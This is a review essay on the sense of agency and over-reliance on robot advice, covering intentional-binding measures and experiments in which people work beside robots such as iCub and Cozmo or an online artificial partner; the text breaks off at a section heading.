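# Sense of agency and over-reliance on robot advice

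## What the sense of agency is and when reliance on advice becomes too much

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. People feel it when they flip a switch and the room lights up, and it may weaken when a machine shares the work. Over-reliance on advice means following a machine's wrong advice when one could have done better. Researchers mostly study the two in separate experiments, but a person working with a robot can show both at once.

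In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* (Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues, 2026), people sat opposite iCub, a humanoid robot, and sorted blue and yellow cubes. For each cube, two bars of mixed blue and yellow appeared on a screen, and the cube belonged in the bin beside the bar with more of its colour. On hard trials, the bars differed by 4 percentage points or less. Before the person could move, the robot turned its head and eyes towards one of the bars. It turned towards the correct bar 80% of the time for some participants and half the time for others.

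Someone who can't tell the bars apart might glance up, see the robot looking left and drop the cube on the left. They moved their own arm, but it's less clear whether they chose the bin. If the cube is in the wrong place, it isn't obvious whose mistake that was.

### The feeling of control, and what it is not

A feeling of control can be mistaken. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, gives the example of pedestrian crossings in New York, where most buttons do nothing because timers run the lights. People press them anyway and rarely notice. In the 1960s the sociologist Henslin observed that cab drivers playing craps in St Louis threw the dice hard when they needed a high number and gently when they needed a low one. Some patients with schizophrenia make the opposite error, watching their own hand pick up a pen and insisting that they are not controlling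 it.

How much control a person feels can differ from how much they have. With a robot, actual control depends partly on robot autonomy, which is how much of the deciding or moving the robot does without the person's command. A robot's autonomy can be raised while the person still feels as much in charge as before.

The sense of agency also differs from body ownership, the feeling that a hand or an arm is one's own. Experiments with a fake hand can separate the two. A person taps with a hidden finger while watching the fake hand tap in time, and soon feels that the fake hand is theirs and that they control it. Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, ran several versions of this with 29 people. If an experimenter lifts the person's finger for them, the fake hand can still feel like their own, but they no longer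 feel that they are moving it. If they tap themselves while the fake hand points the wrong way round, they still feel in control of it but no longer feel that it is theirs. Someone steering a robot arm presumably has a similar experience, feeling in control of the arm without feeling that it is their own.

Responsibility is also different, since it concerns who should answer for what happened. People rely partly on felt agency when they assign responsibility, but someone can be responsible without feeling in control. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, mention reports of Tesla drivers falling asleep while Autopilot was on. A sleeping driver feels no control over the car but is still the person who was supposed to be watching the road. Felt responsibility can also shrink simply because others could have acted, which psychologists call diffusion of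 responsibility. According to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, the presence of a robot can lower felt agency too.

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) distinguishes agency over a decision, over a movement and over an outcome. In the cube task, a person could easily doubt that they chose a bin once the robot has looked at it, even though they still moved their own arm. Kong predicts that suggestions from an AI system will lower people's sense of having made the decision but not their sense of having caused the outcome. No experiment has tested this yet. In most agency research, people press a button and hear a tone, which measures control over outcomes and provides little evidence about decisions.

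Three related terms have separate meanings. Joint agency is the feeling that "we", rather than "I" alone, produced an outcome. Vicarious agency is a feeling of agency over an action that another person or a robot performed. Locus of control is a person's general belief about whether outcomes depend on their own actions or on outside forces, which may differ from how much control they feel at a given moment.

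### The comparator model

The most influential account of where the feeling comes from grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, explain it with a light switch:

1. A person wants the light on. This is the goal.
2. The brain works out a motor command that should achieve it, such as reaching out and pressing the switch.
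3. The muscles receive the command. A copy of it, the "efference copy", feeds a forward model, which predicts what the person is about to see and feel.
4. The hand moves, and the senses register the result.
5. The brain compares the prediction with the result. If they match, the person feels that they did it. If the light stays off or comes on in the wrong colour, the feeling weakens.

On this model, the sense of agency comes from comparing the prediction with the result. The same system also compares the goal with the prediction and with the result, but it uses those comparisons to correct the movement.

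The model explains some odd facts well. People can't tickle themselves, supposedly because the brain predicts the touch and makes it feel weaker. Patients with schizophrenia can tickle themselves and are slow to notice when an experimenter distorts the video of their hand movements. Moore takes both findings as signs that the patients' predictions are unreliable, which would fit their reports of not controlling their own actions.

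The theory that agency comes from matching predicted and actual feedback has trouble explaining why people can feel agency without moving at all. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When participants heard instructions previewing each movement, they felt a good deal of control over those hands. They had issued no motor command, so there was no copy of one and no detailed prediction to match. Wegner's explanation was that people infer they caused an action if the thought came first, the action fitted the thought, and nothing else could plausibly have caused it. A robot partner makes the last condition harder to meet, because the robot could also have caused the action.

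Schreiner and colleagues tested the comparator model more directly. In each of two experiments, 16 people made quick pen strokes at a target on a screen, with their arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but for some strokes near its edge the computer showed the wrong colour. If the comparator model is right, people who miss should feel little control when the target turns green, because that colour does not match the outcome predicted from their movement. Instead, participants rated their control as high after green and low after red, whether or not they had hit the target. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-matching account by a factor of about 10 to the power of 116.

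That number compares only two models and doesn't rule out all the possibilities between them. With near misses, people's predictions may have been too imprecise for the wrong colour to violate them, although the second experiment did allow larger misses. The question also mixed responsibility with control, asking participants how *responsible* they felt for the target's colour on a slider from "no control" to "full control". Their ratings may partly reflect the pleasure of succeeding. Still, if reaching the goal matters this much, a robot that quietly corrects someone's aim could take over actual control while leaving them feeling as capable as before.

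### Cue integration

The other standard account treats agency as a conclusion that the brain draws from several kinds of evidence. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrowed the idea from research on perception, where people who judge an object's size by sight and touch rely more on whichever sense is less noisy. Each cue's weight is its reliability (1 divided by its variance) divided by the total reliability of all the cues. If one cue has a variance of 1 and another a variance of 4, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, which is lower than either cue's variance.

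Beliefs enter through Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, with two cues that are independent of each other:

P(I did it | cues) ∝ P(motor signals | I did it) × P(bodily feedback | I did it) × P(I did it)

The last term is what the person believed before any evidence came in. Suppose the signals from a movement are four times as likely if the person caused an event as if they didn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that they caused it ends up 80% confident. If a robot in the room could also have caused it, and the person therefore starts at 25%, the same signals leave them only 57% confident. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a robot could weaken the feeling of agency without changing the movement or its result.

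On this account, motor predictions usually dominate because they are fast and precise, and outside cues take over when the predictions are poor. Some evidence supports this. Showing people the effect of a movement in advance changes implicit signs of agency more when someone else moves their finger than when they move it themselves. Telling people that another person caused a sound weakens those signs, even when they pressed the key themselves.

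Moore and Fletcher admitted that the evidence was indirect, and suggested varying the reliability of two agency cues independently. Unless researchers measure reliability beforehand, they can make the theory fit almost any result by adjusting the weights afterwards. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* reports that people began to lose their feeling of control over a cursor once a computer was doing nearly all the steering. The proposed explanation is that the mismatch with their own movements had become too clear to discount. This is plausible, but it doesn't test the theory because it was proposed after the result.

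### Reported agency and inferred agency

Explicit agency, also called the judgement of agency, is how much control people say they had when asked. Researchers infer implicit agency from behaviour, without asking about control. They usually infer it from intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Synofzik and colleagues distinguish an automatic *feeling* of agency from a considered *judgement*, which also draws on context and background beliefs. Someone alone in a room who presses a key and hears an unexpected noise may not feel that they made it, but will conclude that they did because nobody else was there. According to Kong, explicit and implicit measures of agency often fail to correlate, which is a reason to use both. A finding that a robot "reduced people's sense of agency" therefore means little unless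 we know whether it reduced the feeling or the judgement.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude that the robot will perform well. Reliance is acting on its advice or leaving a task to it. The two often go together, but a tired person may follow a robot they think is mediocre, and someone careful may double-check the advice even when they think the robot is excellent.

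Most laboratory studies of reliance use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the judge-adviser framework, in which a human "judge" gets advice and decides what to do with it. In the common version the person gives an answer, hears the advice and answers again. When there are only a few options, researchers count how often people switch to the advice. When the answer is a number, they use the weight of advice:

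weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 0.25. Neither measure shows whether the person was right to move. For that, one has to know whether the advice was any good:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
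| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the two errors as accepting incorrect advice and rejecting correct advice. This definition doesn't distinguish a person who followed bad advice because they didn't know the answer from one who gave up a correct answer to follow it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter, counting over-reliance only when a person's first decision was correct and they changed it after receiving wrong advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, which comes closest to testing whether they had the means to do better.

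The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on how it is counted. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from AI systems. Wrong advice misled them on only 1.7% of the occasions when they had started out correct, but they missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, so under-reliance was more common. When two AI systems gave the same wrong answer, however, over-reliance rose above 10%.

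Even the strict count can label sensible decisions as over-reliance. In the cube task, suppose a person working alone is right 70% of the time, the robot is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 cubes, they will disagree on 38, with the robot right on 24 and the person right on 14. Always following the robot means giving up those 14 correct answers, each of which counts as over-reliance, but it still raises the person's score from 70 to 80. If the person can't tell the 14 from the 24, following the robot is the better policy despite those 14 losses. On easy cubes, where the same person might be right 95% of the time, always following the robot would lower their score from 95 to 80.

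The real experiment shows the downside of reliance more clearly than the benefit. On hard cubes, wrong looks from the 80% robot misled people more than wrong looks from the 50% robot. Averaged over right and wrong looks, though, people erred about 19% of the time with the better robot and 21% with the worse one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

### Which comes first

Wen and colleagues worry that a driver who stops feeling in control of a partly automated car may stop actively driving and rely too heavily on the automation. Losing the feeling of control would then lead to over-reliance, but over-reliance could equally lead to losing the feeling. Someone who has placed twenty consecutive cubes wherever the robot looked may reasonably conclude that they aren't deciding very much. Something else could also cause both. When the bars look almost identical, people are unsure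 of themselves, and that alone might make them turn to the robot and feel less in charge of the result.

The cube experiment can't show whether losing the feeling of control makes people follow a robot, because Perez-Osorio and colleagues analysed errors and reaction times, not felt control. To find out, researchers have to measure both the feeling and the following in the same people, even though most people barely notice feeling in control.

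## How felt control is measured in the moment

The simplest way to measure how much control people felt is to ask them right after they act. But they may not have noticed the feeling until asked, so researchers also look for traces of it in how people perceive time, by having them read a clock or estimate a short delay. All these methods concern something the person has just done, while questionnaires on lasting traits ask how much control people have in general.

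### Control ratings

In a rating study, participants do something, see or hear the result, and rate their sense of control on a scale. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had 78 people press a key that produced a tone. After each block of trials, participants rated how confident they were that their key presses had produced the tones, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("very much"). The average rating was 6.99 when the tone came 50 milliseconds (ms) after the press and 5.90 when the delay varied between 200 and 1,200 ms, although the presses caused the tones in both conditions.

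Researchers can also ask people about single trials. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, asked participants after about one trial in six how responsible they felt for a colour change they had just seen. Participants marked a point on an unnumbered line, and the computer converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

Asking people whether they caused an action is different from asking whether they felt in control of it. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* gives the example of riding an unfamiliar bicycle, where people know they are causing the movement but don't feel much in control of it. Someone who presses a robot's start button could likewise agree that they caused everything the arm did next but say they had no control over it. Ratings can also be biased, because people like to take credit for good results and may guess what the experimenter hopes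 to hear.

### The clock method

Intentional binding got its name from Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*. Nine people watched a clock hand on a screen that went round once every 2.56 seconds, so that one minute mark on the dial corresponded to about 43 ms. A trial went like this:

1. The participant presses a key whenever they like, without picking a clock position in advance.
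2. In some blocks, a tone sounds 250 ms after the press.
3. The hand keeps turning for another 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and stops at a random position.
4. The participant types in where the hand was when they pressed the key or, in other blocks, when they heard the tone.

The score needs four blocks of 40 trials. In two of them the press or the tone occurs alone, and in the other two they occur together and the participant judges one or the other. For every trial, the judgement error is the reported time minus the actual time, so a positive error means that the person placed the event too late. Then:

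shift = mean error when both events occur − mean error when the event occurs alone

total compression = shift of the press − shift of the tone

Haggard and colleagues' averages were:

| Event judged | Error when alone | Error when together | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | +6 ms | +21 ms | +15 ms |
| Tone | +15 ms | −31 ms | −46 ms |

The perceived time of the press moved 15 ms towards the tone, and that of the tone moved 46 ms towards the press, for a total compression of 61 ms. This is the difference between the 259 ms gap expected from people's errors for single events and the 198 ms gap they reported.

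People misread the clock even when a key press or tone occurs alone, so subtracting 198 from the real gap of 250 would give the wrong answer, 52 ms. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* reports an online experiment in which 76 people placed single key presses 52 ms too early and single tones 18 ms too late. Without the baseline blocks to correct for these errors, the gap between press and tone would look 70 ms too long before binding had any effect.

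Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, list some of the reasons people's clock readings can be wrong. People remember a moving pointer as further along than it was, and faster pointers push their reports later. A key press can last more than 200 ms, so two people may be timing different parts of it. Subtracting the baseline removes these errors only if they are equally large in both conditions. That's harder to guarantee when a robot moves in only one condition, since it may draw people's eyes away from the clock.

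There is no normal amount of binding to compare a result with. *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency* (Khalighinejad, Bahrami and colleagues, 2016) used the same 250 ms gap as the original experiment with 64 people and found shifts of 66 ms for the press and 105 ms for the tone, nearly three times the original compression. Binding also depends on the delay between press and tone. When Haggard and colleagues tested 12 more people, the tone shifted 97 ms towards the press at a delay of 250 ms but only 11 ms at a delay of 650 ms. When the delays were mixed unpredictably, the shift at 250 ms fell to 32 ms. A robot that responds after irregular delays could therefore reduce binding even if the person has just as much control over it.

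Adding the two shifts together can also hide an effect on only one of them. In a study by Khalighinejad and colleagues, participants took turns with another person or a robotic hand. Being able to see the partner act changed how the shift of the press developed over the session, but had no clear effect on the shift of the tone.

### Interval estimation

In interval estimation, the participant acts, something happens shortly afterwards, and they estimate the delay in milliseconds. In a variant called interval reproduction, they hold down a key for as long as the delay seemed to last. Participants don't have to watch a clock, so they can watch a robot instead, but researchers can't tell from a single estimate whether the perceived time of the action or of its effect shifted.

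*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) recommends binding for studying technology because it works over fractions of a second, the timescale of many interactions with computers, and measures agency by degree rather than as a choice between "me" and "not me". In one of the paper's examples, people showed more binding when they triggered a beep by tapping their own arm than when they triggered it by pressing a key.

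The estimates need a baseline as well. Sometimes the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down, and sometimes the participant just watches or listens to two events. The score is:

binding = mean estimate in the baseline condition − mean estimate after a voluntary action

Some researchers treat any underestimate of the delay as binding, without subtracting the underestimate people make when they only watch. Much of *The sense of agency in near and far space* (Kong, Vernet and Farnè, 2026) is devoted to correcting this mistake. In Gutzeit and colleagues' first experiment, people underestimated the delay by 149 ms when their own key press changed a shape's colour and by 79 ms when they only watched a shape appear and change, so binding was the 70 ms difference.

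To find out whether a robot changes binding, researchers have to compare the difference between voluntary and involuntary estimates in two conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people beside a motionless robot estimate a delay at 200 ms after pressing a key themselves and 260 ms after someone pushes their finger down. Beside a moving robot, they estimate 240 ms and 300 ms. Binding is 60 ms in both cases, so the moving robot has only made time seem to pass differently. Someone who looked only at the voluntary presses might wrongly conclude that the moving robot weakened agency, because that estimate rose by 40 ms.

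Kong and colleagues found this sort of error in a published claim that people show more binding when they switch on a nearby light bulb than a distant one. The original researchers had never directly tested the difference in binding, which was about 11 ms on a computer screen and 1 ms on a real table.

### Making a robot smile

In *The impact of facial expression and communicative gaze of a humanoid robot*, Lombardi, Roselli and colleagues (2023) adapted interval estimation to iCub, the robot from the cube task. They replaced the key press with a turn of the head and the tone with the robot's reaction.

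In an experiment by Lombardi and colleagues, the participant looked at a dot on a screen to one side until a message told them they could look at the robot. They then turned and met its eyes. Software detected the eye contact through a camera in one of the robot's eyes and made the robot smile or look sad. The participant then estimated the time between starting to turn their head and seeing the expression, on a scale from 1,000 to 2,500 ms. The researchers took shorter estimates to mean a stronger sense of agency.

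The 24 people in the first experiment gave similar estimates for happy and sad faces. In the second, with 27 new people, the robot always smiled, but first it looked either at the participant or down. Estimates were 1.67 standard deviations shorter when it looked at the participant.

The third experiment reversed this result. Its 35 participants saw every combination of face and gaze, and judged when the robot said "Go" rather than when its face changed. When gaze varied from trial to trial, they estimated 1,072 ms if the robot looked away and 1,180 ms if it looked at them. In the blocks most like the second experiment, with a constant smile and varying gaze, gaze made no significant difference.

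Lombardi and colleagues suggest that the strength of the social signal matters, rather than whether the signal is eye contact or its absence. That could be true, but without a separate measure of signal strength, the explanation would fit a result in either direction. The more basic problem is that the experiments had no passive baseline, such as trials in which the robot smiled without the participant having done anything. By Kong and colleagues' standard, the results show that gaze changed how long the delay seemed, not that it changed binding. The real delay also varied, both with how quickly people turned and because the software checked for eye contact only every half second. Lombardi and colleagues didn't ask for control ratings either, so there is no second measure to help interpret the shorter estimates.

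### Does binding measure agency?

The case for binding depends on comparing voluntary and involuntary movements. Haggard and colleagues used magnetic pulses to the brain to make people's hands twitch, then played a tone 250 ms later. People perceived the twitch 27 ms earlier than when it occurred alone and the tone 31 ms later, so the perceived gap grew by 58 ms instead of shrinking, as it would with binding. When the magnetic device only clicked and nothing moved, the gap barely changed. A tone following some other event therefore isn't enough to produce binding, at least in these nine people.

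However, the twitches came without warning, whereas people know when they are about to press a key. Kong and colleagues tried to remove this difference in virtual reality by adding a cue that made both kinds of press about equally predictable. Participants either pressed a button to light a bulb or had the experimenter push their finger onto it. Their estimates of the delay between press and light didn't differ between the two conditions. The data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference than if there was one for near bulbs, and about four times as likely for distant ones. Both kinds of press produced binding compared with watching a bulb appear and light up.

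A larger study gives the defenders some support. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency*, used electrical pulses to bend a finger onto a switch, and tested 48 people with the clock method. The perceived time of voluntary presses shifted 36 ms towards the tone, which was significant. The shifts for forced presses and for pulses too weak to move the finger were only 13 to 15 ms, and weren't significant. Nagai and colleagues conclude that the shift of the action can distinguish voluntary from forced movement. But they compared each shift with zero, not with the other shifts, so they didn't show that 36 ms was reliably more than 15 ms. People also perceived the tone as significantly earlier in every condition, including when the pulses were too weak to move the finger.

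Critics propose the simpler explanation that people perceive causes and effects as closer together in time, whoever or whatever the cause is. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* reports binding when a mechanical device causes the effect. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, by Keisuke Suzuki, Warrick Roseboom and colleagues, people in virtual reality either pressed a virtual key or watched a recorded press that matched it in space and time, and binding was equally large in both cases. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post about the experiment, explains that the brain may pull together any sensations it attributes to a common cause. An intention to act would then be one of several clues to a common cause.

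Gutzeit and colleagues' second experiment is the hardest for defenders to answer, because people acted voluntarily in both conditions. In one, 40 participants pressed a key and a white shape turned yellow. In the other, the shape had been changing colour at random before they pressed the key, and then changed one last time. Participants felt responsible for the yellow shape but not for the randomly changing one. They underestimated the delay between key press and colour change by 131 ms for the yellow shape and 143 ms for the randomly changing one, so there was no extra binding when they felt responsible. The ten people who felt least responsible for the random changes rated their responsibility at 5 out of 100 on average, compared with 90 for the yellow shape. Even among them, binding didn't differ reliably between the two conditions.

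This result is also a problem for the causal explanation, since participants presumably didn't think they had caused the random changes. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people group events that seem to belong to the same episode. But the causal explanation could still hold, because the key press did trigger the last random change, and the changes then stopped. Some automatic process might have detected this connection even though participants denied being responsible. Participants also had full control of their finger in both conditions, so binding shouldn't have changed if it reflects control over the movement rather than over its result.

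On balance, the critics are right that binding isn't specific to intention. It could still be sensitive to agency, because a person's action causing an outcome is one way two events can be connected. But if a robot changes binding, it may have done so by changing people's attention, their expectations or the timing of what they see. Researchers have to keep all of these the same across conditions before they can attribute the change to agency.

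### When ratings and binding disagree

Dewey and Knoblich found almost no sign that people who reported more control also showed more binding, as they should if ratings and binding measured the same thing. The correlations between binding and ratings in the same task were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.13 at the three delays, none of them significant. Binding at one delay did predict binding at the others, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.72, so the binding scores weren't just noise. These results call for some caution because it was fairly obvious who was causing the tones, and most people gave medium to high ratings, which left less variation for binding to predict.

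Other studies have mixed results. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* cites some that found no correlation and others that found a positive one, and suggests that binding may track judgements of control or responsibility but not judgements of having caused something. This would fit Dewey and Knoblich's result, since they asked whether people's key presses had *produced* the tones. It fits less well with Gutzeit and colleagues, who asked about responsibility and found that ratings changed while binding didn't. In a virtual-reality experiment, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* reports that shorter estimates were linked to higher agency ratings for active movements at a 200 ms delay, but not at 400 or 600 ms, and not for passive movements at any delay.

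Some disagreements between measures come from the statistics. In Nagai and colleagues' second experiment, 17 people pressed a switch while receiving electrical pulses, some of which sped up their finger. Pulses that came 20 ms after the movement began produced a significant shift of the action towards the tone but only middling agency ratings. With weak pulses that didn't move the finger, people gave the highest ratings but showed no significant shift. The average shift was 23 ms in both cases, but it was significant only with the 20 ms pulses because people varied less.

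A real disagreement between ratings and binding has several possible explanations. If ratings fall and binding stays the same, people may have changed their minds about who was responsible even though the movement felt the same. Binding may also be insensitive to whatever changed. Unchanged binding doesn't show that people unconsciously still felt in control. As Kong and colleagues point out, calling a measure "implicit" means only that nobody asked about agency, not that it detects a hidden feeling of agency. If binding falls and ratings stay the same, the robot may have weakened a feeling that people don't notice, or just distracted them. The measures also diverged when Le and colleagues (2026) had people work alongside a robot.

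Binding concerns outcomes rather than decisions, so to learn whether people who followed iCub's gaze felt they had chosen the bin, a researcher would have to ask them.

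## What happens to felt control when a robot works alongside

People usually report feeling slightly less control if a robot could also have acted, even when they know that they acted and the robot didn't. In other experiments, people seem to feel some agency over what the robot does. Both effects could occur at once, since someone can feel less individual control while still feeling that "we" did something.

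### Stopping a balloon beside a robot

The clearest example of reduced felt control comes from a balloon game in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). Thirty people took turns sitting opposite Cozmo, a toy robot about 20 cm long that moves on tracks. On a screen lying flat between them, a balloon swelled towards a pin, and the player could stop it by tapping a cube. The longer players waited, the fewer points they lost. They lost 46 to 60 points if they stopped the balloon almost at once, and 1 to 15 if they stopped it past half its full size. Waiting was risky because the balloon sped up at an unpredictable moment, and players lost 80 to 100 points if it burst.

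For half of the 120 trials, Cozmo rolled away from its cube and went to sleep, leaving the player to play alone. For the other half, it woke up and waited by its cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon, the player lost nothing. The researchers programmed it to step in on 60% of the shared trials, and only if the player hadn't acted by the time the inflation was 90% complete. After each trial, players saw how many points they had lost and rated how much control they had felt over that outcome, from 1 ("no control") to 8 ("full control").

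The main comparison included only trials in which the player stopped the balloon and a dot on the screen confirmed it. Players rated their control at 6.50 on average when alone and 6.23 when Cozmo was awake and could also have acted. The estimated drop was 0.29 rating points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45). Worse results can't explain the drop, because players lost slightly fewer points on these trials with Cozmo awake (9.5 on average, compared with 10.1 alone).

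The robot's effect was small. Losing one standard deviation more points than usual lowered the ratings by 0.47, which was more than the robot did. But the effect had also appeared in a first version of the game. *Reduced Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2018) reports almost the same ratings from the 18 people who played it.

### Why the air pump matters

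Adding Cozmo to the game gave the player a partner, and it also meant that the balloon might stop without the player doing anything. The second change could weaken the player's feeling of control even if the player didn't see the robot as an agent.

To separate them, Ciardo and colleagues replaced Cozmo with two air pumps and tested 30 new people. They told players that the new pump, which still had its price tag on, would inflate the balloon until it burst, but that the old one was faulty and sometimes broke down. The old pump failed on the same schedule as Cozmo's taps, at 90% of the inflation on 60% of trials. The player lost no points when it broke down, so a breakdown was as good for the player's score as Cozmo's help. If control ratings fell with Cozmo only because the balloon might stop inflating without the player's action, they should have fallen with the old pump too.

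In a third experiment, players had Cozmo as a partner on one day and a person on another. The person's face was hidden, and they followed instructions over headphones to act on the same schedule as the robot. The analysis excluded four of the 30 players because Cozmo's app crashed.

| What else could stop the balloon | People | Rating without it | Rating with it | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
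| Cozmo (2018) | 18 | 6.47 | 6.21 | 0.27 |
| Cozmo (2020) | 30 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 0.29 |
| Faulty air pump | 30 | 5.82 | 5.72 | 0.09, not significant |
| Cozmo or a person, averaged | 26 | 6.58 | 6.28 | 0.33 |

Ciardo and colleagues conclude that ratings fall when people see their partner as an *intentional* agent, meaning one that plans and acts on purpose. Their explanation, drawn from earlier experiments with human partners, is that people deciding when to tap also imagine what the partner might do. This makes it harder to choose their own action, and actions that are harder to choose feel less controlled. A faulty pump doesn't interfere in this way because it has no plans to imagine.

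The pump is a clever control, but it doesn't fully support this conclusion. Cozmo's effect was significant and the pump's wasn't, but that doesn't show the two effects differed. The difference between them is 0.20 points, and the published statistics imply a standard error of at least about 0.12, so it falls short of the usual threshold for significance. People also rated their control lower throughout the pump experiment, and they stopped the balloon earlier when the old pump was running, perhaps because they didn't trust it.

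The robot differed from the pump in more than its apparent intentions. Cozmo moved around, had its own 2,500 points to protect and appeared in a made-up ranking of the best players. When the player stopped the balloon, the player lost points and Cozmo did not. Someone might rate their control lower because they felt saddled with the loss, a social reaction that has little to do with imagining the robot's plans.

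The drop in felt control didn't differ significantly between Cozmo and the human partner, but with 26 players, the confidence interval includes differences of up to about 0.18 points, more than half the size of the drop itself. Players' ratings of how lifelike, likeable and intelligent Cozmo seemed also didn't predict how much control they felt when playing with it. One might expect some connection if seeing the robot as an agent causes the drop, although 26 people are too few to rule one out.

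### Leaving it to the robot

Ciardo and colleagues link their results to diffusion of responsibility, which may be why a bystander is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They warn that people might hold back in the same way around robots, and recommend that robots in places such as hospitals be able to detect and respond to emergencies.

The figures suggest that players left some of the work to Cozmo. In the first experiment of 2020, the balloon burst on 20.8% of trials when people played alone and 14.3% when Cozmo was awake. The lower rate includes the 60% of shared trials on which Cozmo was there to rescue the balloon. If it was never late, all the bursts happened in the other 40%, where the balloon must have burst about 36% of the time, compared with 20.8% when people played alone. The same calculation gives 14% for the old pump and 11% for the new one. Cozmo received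 its commands over Wi-Fi and may sometimes have tapped too late, so the true figure for the robot could be lower than 36%.

A player who never tapped, leaving the balloon entirely to Cozmo, would have lost nothing on 60% of the shared trials and about 90 points on the rest, for an average loss of 36 points per trial. When players stopped the balloon themselves, they lost only about 9.

### A partner with no body

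To test whether a partner on a screen has the same effect, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, moved the game online and measured binding as well as control ratings. Participants believed their partner, a smiling emoji called "Bobby", was an artificial agent. Bobby was really a simple program that stepped in on 30% of shared trials, and only after a growing circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

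A trial went like this:

1. A white circle grows on the screen, and the participant presses the space bar to stop it before it turns red.
2. The press produces a tone, and between 600 and 1,000 ms later the circle turns green.
3. The participant sees how many points they lost and who acted.
4. They hold down the space bar for as long as the delay between the tone and the colour change seemed to last.
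5. They rate their control over the outcome from 1 to 100.

The binding score was the reproduced delay divided by the real one, so a lower number means more binding. The first experiment, with 123 people after exclusions, compared working alone with working alongside Bobby. The second, with 102 people and slightly longer delays, added a condition in which Bobby watched but couldn't act.

| | Control, first experiment | Delay ratio, first experiment | Control, second experiment | Delay ratio, second experiment |
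|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 0.98 | 72 | 0.89 |
| Bobby only watching | – | – | 70 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63 | 0.91 | 62 | 0.84 |

People reported less control when Bobby could act than when they were alone, but their binding increased. The fall in ratings is well supported, but the evidence for the increase in binding is much weaker. Across the two experiments, the binding data were only about three times as likely if binding differed between working alone and working with Bobby as if it did not.

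When Bobby only watched, neither control ratings nor binding differed reliably from working alone. People also felt reliably more in control when Bobby watched than when it could act, so its presence alone wasn't enough to lower their ratings. Binding in the watching condition fell between the other two conditions and didn't differ reliably from either, so it is unclear whether binding increases only when the partner can act.

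### Why would binding increase?

Le and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing a considered judgement of agency from an automatic feeling of it. When people judge their agency, they give some of the credit to a partner who might have acted, which lowers their ratings. The researchers suggest two ways Bobby could strengthen the automatic feeling, which would also strengthen binding.

Binding may have been stronger with Bobby because people had more choice. Someone working alone has to stop the circle or take the largest loss, but with Bobby there they can also wait and hope that Bobby stops it. Earlier studies found more binding when people had more options, so choosing to act when they could have waited may have strengthened it here too. The brain may also mark a person's own actions more strongly when either agent could stop the circle, to avoid confusing them with the partner's.

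Both explanations fit the results, but the researchers had made no prediction about binding. Testing people with a circle that sometimes stopped by itself, like a balloon on the faulty pump, could help distinguish the two. People could still choose to wait, but they would have no partner to confuse themselves with. If binding increased anyway, that would favor the explanation based on choice.

Le and colleagues also consider two other explanations. Watching Bobby might have been mentally demanding, and mental load can distort people's sense of time. But earlier research found that load reduces binding, so it should have had the opposite effect. Binding might also arise when the brain merges sights and sounds into a single event. That can't easily explain the difference, because people pressed the same key, heard the same tone and saw the same colour change whether or not Bobby was there.

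Another possibility is that Bobby made time seem to pass differently. In the passive baseline, people watched the circle stop by itself, but Bobby wasn't on the screen. As with the smiling iCub, it's therefore unclear whether the partner changed binding or would have made any delay seem shorter. The researchers could find out by repeating the baseline with Bobby on the screen.

The trials being compared may also have differed. In the first experiment, people stopped the circle on 82% of trials when alone and 68% with Bobby, because Bobby took over some of the circles they had left until late. Le and colleagues found no reliable link between how often people acted and either measure, so people who left more circles to Bobby didn't reliably report less control over the ones they stopped. This is some evidence against the worry, but it doesn't show that people stopped the circles at the same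 size in both conditions.

### A humanoid, a motor and a person

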